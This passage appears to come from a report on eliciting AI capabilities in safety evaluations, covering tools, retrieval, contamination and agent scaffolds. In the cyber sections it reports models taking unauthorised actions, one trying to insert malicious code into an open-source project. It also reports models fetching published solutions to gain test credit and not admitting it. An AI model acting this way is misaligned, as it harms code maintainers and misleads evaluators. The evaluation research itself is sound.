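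Feedback from tools helps because it lets the model correct its mistakes. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. Without feedback, it completes all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If a tool exposes every mistake and the model gets one more try at each step, with the same odds, its success rate rises to 96% per step and about 66% for the whole task. These numbers are invented, and real tools miss some mistakes, but the example shows how a tool can raise the success rate without any change to the model.

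Models can also use tools for exact computation. A model that may make mistakes converting a large number to bytes without tools can run a line of Python that does it reliably.

### CyberSecEval 2 and Naptime

The best-known example of a test that left tools out is in *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests from Meta. Some of its tasks involved finding and exploiting flaws in small C++ programs. The model received a program's whole source code and had to reply with only an input that would trigger the flaw. It couldn't write out any reasoning or run anything. Scores were low, and Bhatt and colleagues concluded that models had "a ways to go" before doing well.

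Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, ran the same tests with a system called Naptime, which gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger. The model could also report success, and a separate program then checked the claim.

One run, published in full, shows the loop at work. The program reads a number, then a length, then a string of that length, which it copies into a 32-byte space without checking that the string fits. Under Meta's rules, GPT-4 answered with four Bs and a row of As. This fails because the program reads the first four As as the length, more than a billion, and stops with an error when it can't find a string that long.

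With Naptime, the model made nearly the same mistake. It left out the first number, so the program again read four As as the length. But this time the debugger returned the error and the values the program had read. The model worked out that its input was misaligned, added the missing number, ran the program again and crashed it.

Google's post gives as its headline figures a rise from 0.05 to 1.00 on the "buffer overflow" tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the "advanced memory corruption" tests. These rises combine several changes. The new scores are based on up to 20 attempts, while the old ones allowed only one. The model that reached 0.76 was GPT-4 Turbo, which Meta had earlier scored at 0.16, so the 0.24 presumably belongs to another model.

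Glazunov and Brand also reran Meta's prompt with repeated attempts, which makes it possible to separate the two effects for GPT-4 Turbo:

| Test | No tools, 1 attempt | No tools, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption, easy shortcut removed | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

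On buffer overflow tasks, one attempt with Naptime scored much higher than 20 attempts without it, and the successes without tools were all partial solutions.

On memory corruption, Naptime alone added 0.04 and repetition alone added 0.10, but the two together added 0.44. An evaluator who tried each change separately would have badly underestimated their combined effect. Glazunov and Brand hoped models would explore several ideas within one run, but found this very inefficient. Models did better when they explored one idea per run, over many runs.

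Two other details make the memory corruption result smaller. Google had added software that detects crashes more reliably, which alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score without tools from 0.16 to 0.32. Some of the test programs also had an unintended easy way to crash them, and once that was removed, GPT-4 Turbo's best score was 0.55.

The comparison doesn't isolate tools completely either. Naptime let the model reason at length, which Meta's prompt forbade, so the scores in the "Naptime" columns also reflect the longer reasoning. The prompt's wording affected scores too. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on buffer overflow rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

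Weaker models gained little from the tools. With 20 attempts at the buffer overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 without Naptime and 0.21 with it. On the corrected memory tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score for a single attempt fell from 0.27 to 0.22 with the tools. Glazunov and Brand think a model needs a certain level of ability before it can chain tool calls reliably. If so, an evaluator who finds that tools add nothing to one model can't assume they will add nothing to its successor.

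Glazunov and Brand called their results "admittedly rather basic" vulnerability research, done on isolated puzzles that always contain a bug, and did not claim to have built a dangerous hacking system. Their complaint was that a breakthrough could go unnoticed if the testing method did not allow for it.

### How cyber evaluations equip models in 2026

Serious cyber evaluations now routinely include tools. In 2025 OpenAI already gave its models Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with common hacking tools, and software for running commands in it. In the 2026 tests of Astra, OpenAI added debuggers, disassemblers and, in some tests, web access.

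eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute gave models unrestricted internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards to measure their maximum capability. This setup carries risk, since the models took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and, in the most serious case, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute said that none of the attempts caused real-world harm.

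So evaluators have a good reason to close the network, but doing so also removes the documentation, published research and downloadable software that a real attacker would have. Whether to allow internet access now probably matters more in these tests than whether to allow a debugger.

### Documents in place of knowledge

Retrieval uses the same loop, with a search engine as the tool. The agent sends a query, gets back a ranked list of pages with short extracts, opens some of them and pulls out what it needs. A user can also paste in a document instead. Either way, the model can use facts that aren't stored in its weights.

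In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make an open-weight model that would stay ignorant of dangerous biology even if someone retrained it, by removing the relevant text before training began.

The researchers first used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. A program then searched the training data for those terms and flagged any document that contained at least two. In the strict version, the researchers deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the data in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and restored some of them. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on each version, and one more on unfiltered data for comparison.

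The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but no better than chance on hazardous biology when the test didn't show the answer options together.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the biology that had been filtered out of their training data, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted substantially, whereas earlier safeguards, added after training, typically fail within several hundred steps. This is good evidence, though the researchers acknowledge its limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone who can run it can cheaply extend it. The researchers expect good training data to be harder to get than computing time.

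Filtering removed facts from the models, but they could still answer questions when given a document containing those facts. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each. In the closed-book version the test model saw only the question, and in the open-book version it also saw the abstract. The filtered models performed well on the open-book version, as did the unfiltered one.

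A closed-book test is therefore least informative about models that developers have made safer by filtering their training data. Filtering lowers the closed-book score but leaves the open-book score roughly unchanged, so the gap between them grows. OpenAI, for example, lists the removal of sensitive weapons-related content from training data among the safeguards for its deep research agent.

One safeguard, circuit breaking, did help when models were given documents. It is a form of further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, and models that had it resisted answering even when given the abstract. But when O'Brien and colleagues both fine-tuned the models and gave them the abstracts, every defence failed, including combinations of defences. As with Naptime, the two changes together had an effect that neither had alone.

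The open-book test is limited as a guide to danger because it measures reading, but not finding the right paper or combining it with others. The researchers gave the model the right abstract, and had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with it. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person with a search engine could look up the same facts, in which case the model adds little. This objection is fair when the facts are easy to find, but much weaker when they are in an obscure paper that the person would never have come across.

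### What browsing added to OpenAI's biology tests

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) allows a more realistic check, because OpenAI ran the same agent with and without its browser. On most of the biology tests, the browser made little difference:

- On questions about faults in published laboratory protocols, the agent scored 27% without browsing and 28% with it.
- On unpublished questions about practical know-how, it scored 68% without and 72% with.
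- On a published test of hazardous knowledge, it scored 87% without and 90% with.

Retrieval can add little when a model already scores 87%, and most of the test questions either could be answered without retrieval or required judgment that no web page would supply. These small gains are therefore weak evidence that retrieval hardly matters for biology.

For OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), SecureBio tested the agent on ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search, such as one about a fact that appears in only one publication. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. The sample is tiny, and SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which biases the comparison against o3. Still, literature search plausibly explains the agent's higher score, because the agent did no better than o3 on 15 hard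 virology questions that didn't require it.

SecureBio's virologists also noticed that the agent gave more accurate citations and links than earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach. This is directly relevant to the objection that people could search for themselves.

A model can also have a browser without using it. Partway through SecureBio's work, the agent apparently stopped making long chains of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of thought. On two sets of questions, its scores fell below o3's. A report that listed the browser under "tools" would have been accurate but misleading. Skill with a browser also depends on training. OpenAI had trained deep research to search, click and read, and later trained the gpt-oss models to do the same in its worst-case study.

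### When the search finds the answer key

So far, leaving out search has made scores too low, but including it can make them too high because many tests and their answers are on the web.

On OpenAI's hacking challenges, browsing raised deep research's score with up to 12 attempts from 55% to 91% at university level and from 47% to 70% at professional level. OpenAI then read the runs and found many in which the agent had come across a published solution to the challenge. When it removed those runs, the single-attempt score with browsing fell from 56.8% to 39% at university level and from 29.6% to 17.7% at professional level. These lower scores were within the margin of error of the scores without browsing.

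That correction may be slightly too large, since some of the removed runs might have succeeded without the hint. But most of the apparent benefit of browsing was clearly an artefact.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term for cases where an agent's search turns up the test question, or a near-copy, together with its answer. A developer can't prevent this by cleaning the training data, which is where the answers are in ordinary contamination. On three common benchmarks, the agents tested in the paper found the answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, for about 3% of questions.

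Wang and colleagues looked more widely, at six sets of medical questions. They ran one agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, with search on and off, and used a language model to judge whether any page the agent had opened revealed the answer. The last column of the table gives the share of questions for which a page did.

| Questions | Search off | Search on | Gain (points) | Answer found online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
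| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.3 | 2.7% |
| MMLU (medical) | 92.0% | 94.9% | 2.9 | 7.7% |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 14.9 | 24.3% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0 | 3.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 12.2 | 0.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (149 questions) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 9.4 | 2.0% |

A leaked answer can add at most one correct response, so the last column limits how much of the gain could come from copying. Copying could account for the whole gain in the first four rows, but for less than one of the 12 points gained on MedXpertQA. Most of that gain must come from something else, most likely legitimate help from the web. The limit is inexact because the judge missed some leaks. It caught 83% of them on the one set where people fully checked its work.

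Wang and colleagues estimate that scores on Humanity's Last Exam were inflated by up to 4%. That figure matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions and its score on those where no benchmark-related page appeared in the search results. Treating this difference as inflation assumes that the two sets of questions are equally hard. Leaked answers could have added two points at most, because only three of the 149 questions had one.

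Leakage can be common without inflating a score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

Models sometimes look for answers online even when nobody has given them a browser. In tests on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, NIST found GPT-5 using curl, a standard command for downloading web pages, to fetch a solution from an online write-up. A terminal with a network connection is a retrieval tool, even if the evaluator doesn't think of it as one. NIST counted such cases in 0.3% of Cybench logs, which it describes as a lower bound. More recently, UK AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating in its cyber evaluations had attempted it. CyberScoop noted that the shortcuts included searching the internet for solutions. According to UK AISI, models also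 did not reliably admit cheating when asked, so evaluators have to read the logs.

Models can answer some questions on search benchmarks from memory, so a high score is weaker evidence of search ability than it seems. One model solved 44.5% of BrowseComp, a benchmark meant to test searching, with no search tools, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*. Another solved 62% of the Chinese version. Those figures come from *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark that uses recent, time-bound questions to avoid this problem.

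### What a blocklist takes away

The usual remedy is a blocklist of sites that the agent may not open. OpenAI blocks pages that contain answers to its tests. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy fell on the questions whose answers had been there.

Blocklists miss a lot because answers appear on more sites than anyone can list. Wang and colleagues found them on homework sites, forums and exam-preparation pages. Filtering by date is no more reliable. Researchers who test forecasting on past events often tell the search engine to return only pages from before the event. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues found that Google's filter still let through a page that directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions, and DuckDuckGo's did so for 55%.

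A longer list can block too much, because a page that leaks an answer may also be one that an honest researcher would read. Valyu, a commercial research agent that appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on MedQA but a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Blocking PubMed would prevent those leaks, but it would also cut the agent off from the medical literature. Blocking GitHub would cause a similar problem. NIST counts it as cheating when a model that is supposed to fix a software bug looks up the repaired version there, and for that test it is. But programmers also use GitHub for documentation and examples, and in ordinary work they should check whether somebody has already fixed the bug.

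Whether a page counts as leakage therefore depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a model can't break into systems with unknown flaws, a published solution invalidates the test. If the claim covers systems with well-known flaws, published attacks are part of what a real attacker would use.

Leaked answers generally raise a model's score, so a high score is no longer good evidence that the model has reached a threshold. But if the model stays below the threshold even with the leaks, the evidence that it falls short is stronger. OpenAI applied this reasoning to deep research, which remained below OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity even on "our most generous estimate", an estimate that included the contaminated runs.

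Five months later, for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI relied on hacking challenges without browsing so that the model couldn't look up solutions. This also excluded every legitimate use of the web, although the product can always browse. The test therefore errs toward understating the model's capability, which is the wrong direction for a conclusion that the model is below High.

Pham et al. found in *SealQA* that noisy search results can mislead even strong reasoning models, so an evaluator looking for the best score should test with and without search. The cleanest way to do this is with questions that have never been online. OpenAI had 350 such virology questions from SecureBio to test deep research, so it could leave the browser on without worrying about leaked answers. It found that browsing improved the score because the agent came across useful information.

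OpenAI could have taken the same approach in its most realistic cyber test of ChatGPT agent, a simulated attack on the network of a small online shop. The scenario was custom-made, so a published solution was unlikely to exist. The intended attack relied partly on known web vulnerabilities, which an attacker would look up. But OpenAI ran the test with the browser off, and no model completed the attack without being given part of the solution code.

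## Agent scaffolding: the same model in different software

Two evaluators can give a model the same tools and still get very different scores, because the scaffold controls what the model sees at each step, how its text becomes a command and how much of its earlier work it can still see. As with tools, evaluators can rarely rule out by argument that someone will use a different scaffold, since anyone with API access can write or download one.

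### The parts of a scaffold

A scaffold starts with a prompt that describes the model's situation and how it should act. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents, have long prompts that include an instruction to keep a to-do list on long tasks. A list should stop the model from losing its place, but it can also keep the model following a bad plan. In one run for METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, noticed only at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering more help, although there was no user.

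The action loop determines when the model plans and when it acts. In ReAct, the simplest common loop, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. It can change course at any time, but it can also drift off task. A planner-then-executor scaffold prevents some of this drift by having the model write a whole plan without tools, then having a fresh copy of the model carry it out. However, a weak model may plan badly. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested this scaffold with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on the easier questions in GAIA, a test for general assistants. Haiku got 22.6% right, about 23 percentage points less than with its best scaffold.

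The command format, in which the model writes its tool calls, causes some basic failures. An overly long output can crowd out everything else in the model's context, and a command that hangs stalls the run. In 2024, METR found that one public scaffold performed very poorly until METR added its own code for cutting long outputs and stopping stuck commands.

A scaffold can cause failures of its own. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds, one of which kills any command after 30 seconds. A slow test suite can't finish in that time, and testing after the last edit roughly doubled the odds of success for all three models. The other two scaffolds had no time limit, but their version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, differed from the grader's. In 13 runs, an agent rebuilt a component with its own version and the grader then crashed.

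Memory matters because a model's context window limits how much text it can read at once. When a long run exceeds that limit, the scaffold can drop the oldest messages, which keeps the run going but makes the model forget what they said. It can also replace them with a summary, which developers call compaction. A good summary preserves the main findings, but a поor one loses details that turn out to matter.

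Some scaffolds have the model propose several actions and then choose among them. In METR's Triframe, an advisor first suggests a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions, and several more rate them. Only the highest-rated action runs. This can catch a mistake before it does damage. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made that kind of mistake on a task that limited its queries to an unknown function. In several runs, it used most of its queries in an automated script that didn't print the answers. Proposing and rating several actions uses extra tokens, though, and a poor rater can reject a good action.

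The last part is delegation, in which the main agent hands work to subagents. A subagent can search a large codebase without filling the main agent's context window, but it may lack information that the main agent has. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of delegation on CORE-Bench, where an agent has to rerun the code of a scientific paper and report a result. GPT-5.4 in Codex solved 37 of 39 tasks without subagents. It solved 37 with up to one subagent running at once, 38 with up to three, 36 with up to six and 38 with up to nine. A single agent could already solve nearly all of these tasks, so the result is weak evidence about jobs like the 29-hour search for browser flaws in which OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 subagents.

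### METR's experiment with GPT-4

METR's study accompanying its 2024 guidelines measured how scaffolding and a developer's training each affected performance on the same tasks. The models are now long out of date, so the numbers are only of historical interest.

METR started with the raw GPT-4, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, and put it in a basic scaffold with a short prompt and two tools, Bash and Python. Next it put two released versions of GPT-4 in the same scaffold, the later one from June 2023. It then kept the June version and improved the scaffold in three stages:

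1. It switched to OpenAI's chat format and its standard syntax for calling tools.
2. It added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, browsing and vision, adjusted the prompt and made the agent more robust.
3. It had the agent generate eight possible actions at every step and take the one that a reward model rated highest. The reward model was the same model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

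The 195 tasks came in 12 families, from fixing broken servers to cloning a simple game. METR ran each task in the small families three times and gave every task a budget of 500,000 tokens, meant to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needs. Performance had levelled off by that point, so the limit probably did not hold the agents back.

OpenAI's training raised the success rate from 5% to 30%, about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. All of METR's scaffold work raised the rate from 30% to 38%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

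The scaffold may still have made a difference. Each of the two scores had a margin of error of 6 points. If the errors are independent, the true gain could be anything from about zero to about 16 points, and the higher figure is the one that matters for setting an upper bound.

METR also ran the same model in two public agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain library. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic agent. METR concluded that small changes in prompting or scaffolding can easily make a model perform worse by accident. An evaluator who used only AutoGPT would have reported too low a score without any sign that something was wrong.

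METR gives two reasons why its estimates could be too high. It selected tasks partly because they seemed likely to show differences between these agents, and for some task families it first checked that an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo could solve at least something. This selection may exaggerate the differences. METR also spent only a day or two prompting the raw GPT-4, so the starting score of 5% was probably lower than it would have been with more work.

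There are more reasons why the estimates could be too low:

- The tasks were not mainly about dangerous abilities. OpenAI had perhaps trained GPT-4 less on those, which would leave more room for easy improvements.
- METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, not with full access to the weights.
- It left out obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations of the tasks.
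- It developed its techniques on GPT-4 and merely transferred them to GPT-3.5 Turbo. With equal effort GPT-3.5 Turbo might have done better, and METR's gains would then look larger compared with the step between the two models.

The mix of tasks limits the result further. Three families of question answering made up 55% of the weighted score, while the two hacking tasks made up 2%. The experiment is therefore very weak evidence of how much a scaffold adds to a cyberattack, and a few months later Google's Naptime raised scores on security tasks by far more than 8 points. METR concluded only tentatively that a well-trained model is hard to improve dramatically, and expected "substantial headroom to remain".

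### GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Its scores compare the number of actions the agent needs with the number humans need. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two headline scores for Astra on the same semi-private games, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

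The Standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. It gives the model all the information it needs to solve a game, and the model decides what to write in visible notes that it carries forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

OpenAI had explained in July why this matters, in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol was doing badly in the official harness, and OpenAI looked at the runs. The harness discarded all private reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again every time. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the oldest moves disappeared too. When OpenAI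 retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra point the same way at every level of reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model thinks:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
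| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures compare maximum effort in one harness with high effort in the other. At equal effort, the difference is between 36 and 80 points. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

An evaluator who had only the table's Standard column would also have overestimated how much Astra needs to think to play well. Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness, but by only about 3 points with the Provider Adapter. The second effect is small partly because the scores are so close to 100%, but much of the extra thinking in the Standard harness probably went into reconstructing what the model had already worked out.

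These differences came from the software, since the model was the same, so they don't show progress over time. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, mistook some of the harness's effect for progress by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With the same harness, the improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still enormous, but a good part of the gap in the reports came from the harness.

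According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models compare under equal conditions, while the other shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

An upper bound should use the 99.9%, since it has to hold for the best harness that people could use. Retained reasoning and compaction are also ordinary features, which OpenAI uses in ChatGPT and Codex and recommends to every customer who builds on its API. A claim that Astra could score at most 62.7% would have been wrong on the day it was announced. In its 2024 guidelines, METR already asked for the "best available scaffolding" and, at minimum, some way to manage tasks that outgrow the context window. The Standard harness arguably meets that minimum, but it is clearly not the best available.

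A rich harness may do some of the work that the test was designed to leave to the model. ARC Prize raises this objection about a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra run code. Astra wrote maze solvers and planners for individual games, and ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers had no such help. That is fair when comparing the model with people, but the combined performance is what matters for a claim about danger, because an attacker could also let the model run code.

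A better objection is that developers may have built a harness around the tasks in the test. This hardly applies to retained reasoning and compaction, which contain nothing about the games. It is harder to dismiss for Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, which claims that score for Claude Opus 5 in the vendor's own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Before using the 99.95% figure, an evaluator would need to know which games the developers had seen while working on the harness.

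Even a score of 99.9% does very little to bound a model's general ability, because the model might manage much harder games and the test can't measure how much harder.

### How to measure a scaffold's effect

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, summarises the checklist used across the institute's research teams. The checklist includes a suitable baseline, a specific type of analysis, a pilot study and the usual machine learning precautions against leaked data and against differences between the tasks used to develop a method and those used to test it. Researchers should also look for glaring failures, use tools properly, exhaust the promising prompting techniques and report both negative and positive results.

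For a scaffold, write h₀ for the baseline scaffold and h for the new one. The quantity to estimate is

s(M + h) − s(M + h₀),

with the same model M in both terms. An experiment along the institute's lines would then go roughly as follows:

1. Fix the model, including its exact version, its reasoning setting, its tools and its token budget. Otherwise the difference mixes several changes.
2. Choose a baseline and put honest work into it. A weak baseline makes any new scaffold look good. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who compared scaffolds using a public leaderboard, point out that theirs would have looked "comparatively amazing" against a baseline that couldn't call tools.
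3. Run a small pilot and read the logs. When METR tested Claude Code and Codex, its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and METR had to score those runs again.
4. Develop the new scaffold on one set of tasks, then freeze it.
5. Run both scaffolds on tasks that nobody used during development, several times each, and report the difference with its uncertainty.

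The separation in steps 4 and 5 guards against overfitting, in which a scaffold becomes good at the particular tasks its developers kept testing it on. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on 15 tasks, and every prompt has a 50% chance of succeeding on each task. The prompts will average about 7.5 successes, but the luckiest of the 20 will typically have about 11. On new tasks, that prompt will succeed only about half the time.

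Overfitting can also happen without luck. Nadgir and colleagues describe how developers adjust prompts, time limits and recovery rules until an agent's failures on a benchmark go away. To check for overfitting, they wrote 19 more tasks, mostly in fields that CORE-Bench had not covered, such as physics and engineering. GPT-5.4 in Codex at medium effort solved 17 of them, compared with 37 of 39 on the main set. The small drop could easily be chance with so few tasks, and there is no sign that the high score came mainly from adaptation to the benchmark.

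A cruder failure is a scaffold that contains test answers. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a report that an official scaffold for τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, gives the model solved examples that overlap with the test.

An overfitted scaffold can make an upper bound on a model's capability too low. It scores too high on the development tasks, which is at least a cautious error, but it may do worse on held-out tasks than a more general scaffold would. An evaluator who tests only the overfitted scaffold would then underestimate the model.

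Small samples are a constant problem in scaffold comparisons. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 τ-bench tasks, with one run of each combination. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score from 0.40 to 0.67, a difference of four tasks. But the noise from a single run was about two tasks, and the paper sensibly presents its figures as estimates rather than a hypothesis test.

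More tasks would reduce that noise, but they can't make up for having tried only one or two scaffolds. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out how far. They ask how reliably a benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With n tasks and k scaffolds, the reliability is

R = V / (V + V₁/n + V₂/k + V₃/(nk)).

Here V is the variation from lasting differences between models. V₁ comes from some models suiting certain tasks, V₂ from some models suiting certain scaffolds, and V₃ is the remaining variation. As n grows, the terms containing n shrink toward zero, but V₂/k does not change.

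Hardy and colleagues estimated this reliability at between 0.15 and 0.84 on nine agent benchmarks. Adding more tasks, however many, would raise it by at most 0.10. For ranking fixed pairs of model and scaffold, the reliability is above 0.93 on all nine, so the benchmarks measure the pair well rather than the model. The estimates for single benchmarks are very uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

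The problem is worse when scores are compared with a capability threshold. A scaffold that adds 20 points to every model leaves their order unchanged, so the formula omits its effect, but it could put all of them over the threshold. Hardy and colleagues found absolute scores substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

The institute also uses elicitation to represent particular attackers, who differ in skill, knowledge of the field and computing power. If the attacker is an amateur, that can justify leaving out an expensive set-up with many agents, but it is a weaker reason to leave out a good scaffold that the amateur can download.

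### Whether agent training makes scaffolds matter less

A model trained to act as an agent should depend less on its scaffold, because it already tends to run a command, read the error and try again without being prompted to.

METR's experiment with GPT-4 fits this idea, since training helped much more than scaffolding. So does its February 2026 comparison of scaffolds for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. METR measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It used its own general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, and then Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. The specialised scaffolds were no better. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat plain ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens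 barely changed its result.

METR notes that people normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively, and that its adaptations of them were still rough. Even so, METR was not missing a large gain by not using these products, at least for the two models tested.

The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) also finds a fairly narrow spread on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. It reports 73.2% to 77.6% across three scaffolds for "Claude Opus 4/4.5", but the lowest score is for Opus 4 and the other two are for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with the minimal mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% with the much more elaborate OpenHands, while Anthropic reported 80.9% with its own set-up. This four-point spread is small, but it could matter near a threshold.

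Models also seem to keep some habits when the scaffold changes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* concludes that the model, not the tools, determines how time is spent. Inkling, one of the models it tested, spent 42% to 51% of its time reading and searching in every scaffold. But the share of time GLM-5.3 spent testing and building ranged from 30% to 58% across scaffolds, so the scaffold evidently had some influence too.

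Starace tested the claim most directly. Before collecting any data, he predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. He then ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, the test for general assistants. The scaffolds were ReAct, the planner-then-executor and a design with separate roles for planning, acting and rating progress. The table gives the difference between the best and worst scaffold for each model, excluding runs affected by a software fault.

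| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Within the Claude family, the prediction holds up well on the easier questions but fails on the harder ones, where Opus, the strongest Claude model, has the largest gap. This makes sense if a strong model can solve easy questions in almost any software, while a better scaffold helps more on hard ones. Scaffolding may therefore matter more for dangerous tasks, which are usually hard.

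The 28-point gap may come partly from the tools, because ReAct, where Opus did worst, had different web tools from the other two scaffolds and no text editor. The figure also leaves out the faulty runs. Counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points, and if the fault affected harder questions more often, leaving them out inflates the other two scaffolds' scores. Starace had also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which people would normally use for such questions.

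The starkest example is CORE-Bench, where GPT-5.4 at medium effort solved 94.9% of the tasks in Codex but 51.3% in CORE-Agent, a scaffold built for the benchmark. Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent, solving all 39 tasks there and 92.3% in Claude Code. Nadgir and colleagues attribute many of the failures in CORE-Agent to reading answers from images of charts. GPT-5.4 did this in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs and 1% of its Codex runs, where it mostly took the numbers from the code's output. Reading the images works well when the original code has run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent has given up on that code.

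Training may make a model depend more on its software. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in context, and they do badly when a harness removes it. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code while adapting Claude Code to Claude, which would make the pair's performance hard to match with another scaffold. METR's result is evidence against a large effect of this kind for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Overall, the evidence only partly supports the claim that scaffolds matter less. Elaborate structure often adds little to a well-trained agent, but software that hides the agent's memory from it or steers it toward a bad method can still lower its score by a third or more.

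Gundlach and colleagues advise anyone interested in a model's maximum ability to run it in several scaffolds and take the best result, but even that can be too low. Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of the CORE-Bench tasks with each of two scaffolds, CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but it solved 12 of the 39 tasks with only one of them. Across all three scaffolds tried, it solved every task at least once, as did GPT-5.4. An attacker with one target can try every scaffold on it and needs only one to work. The combined score of 100% is probably partly luck, because using three scaffolds also gives the model three tries at each task.

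## Retries, longer runs and the compute an agent is allowed

A second attempt or a longer run can improve an agent's chance of solving a task, even with the same scaffold. Evaluators have to set limits, usually on attempts, steps, tokens, time or money, because an agent that can't solve a task may otherwise run until someone stops it.

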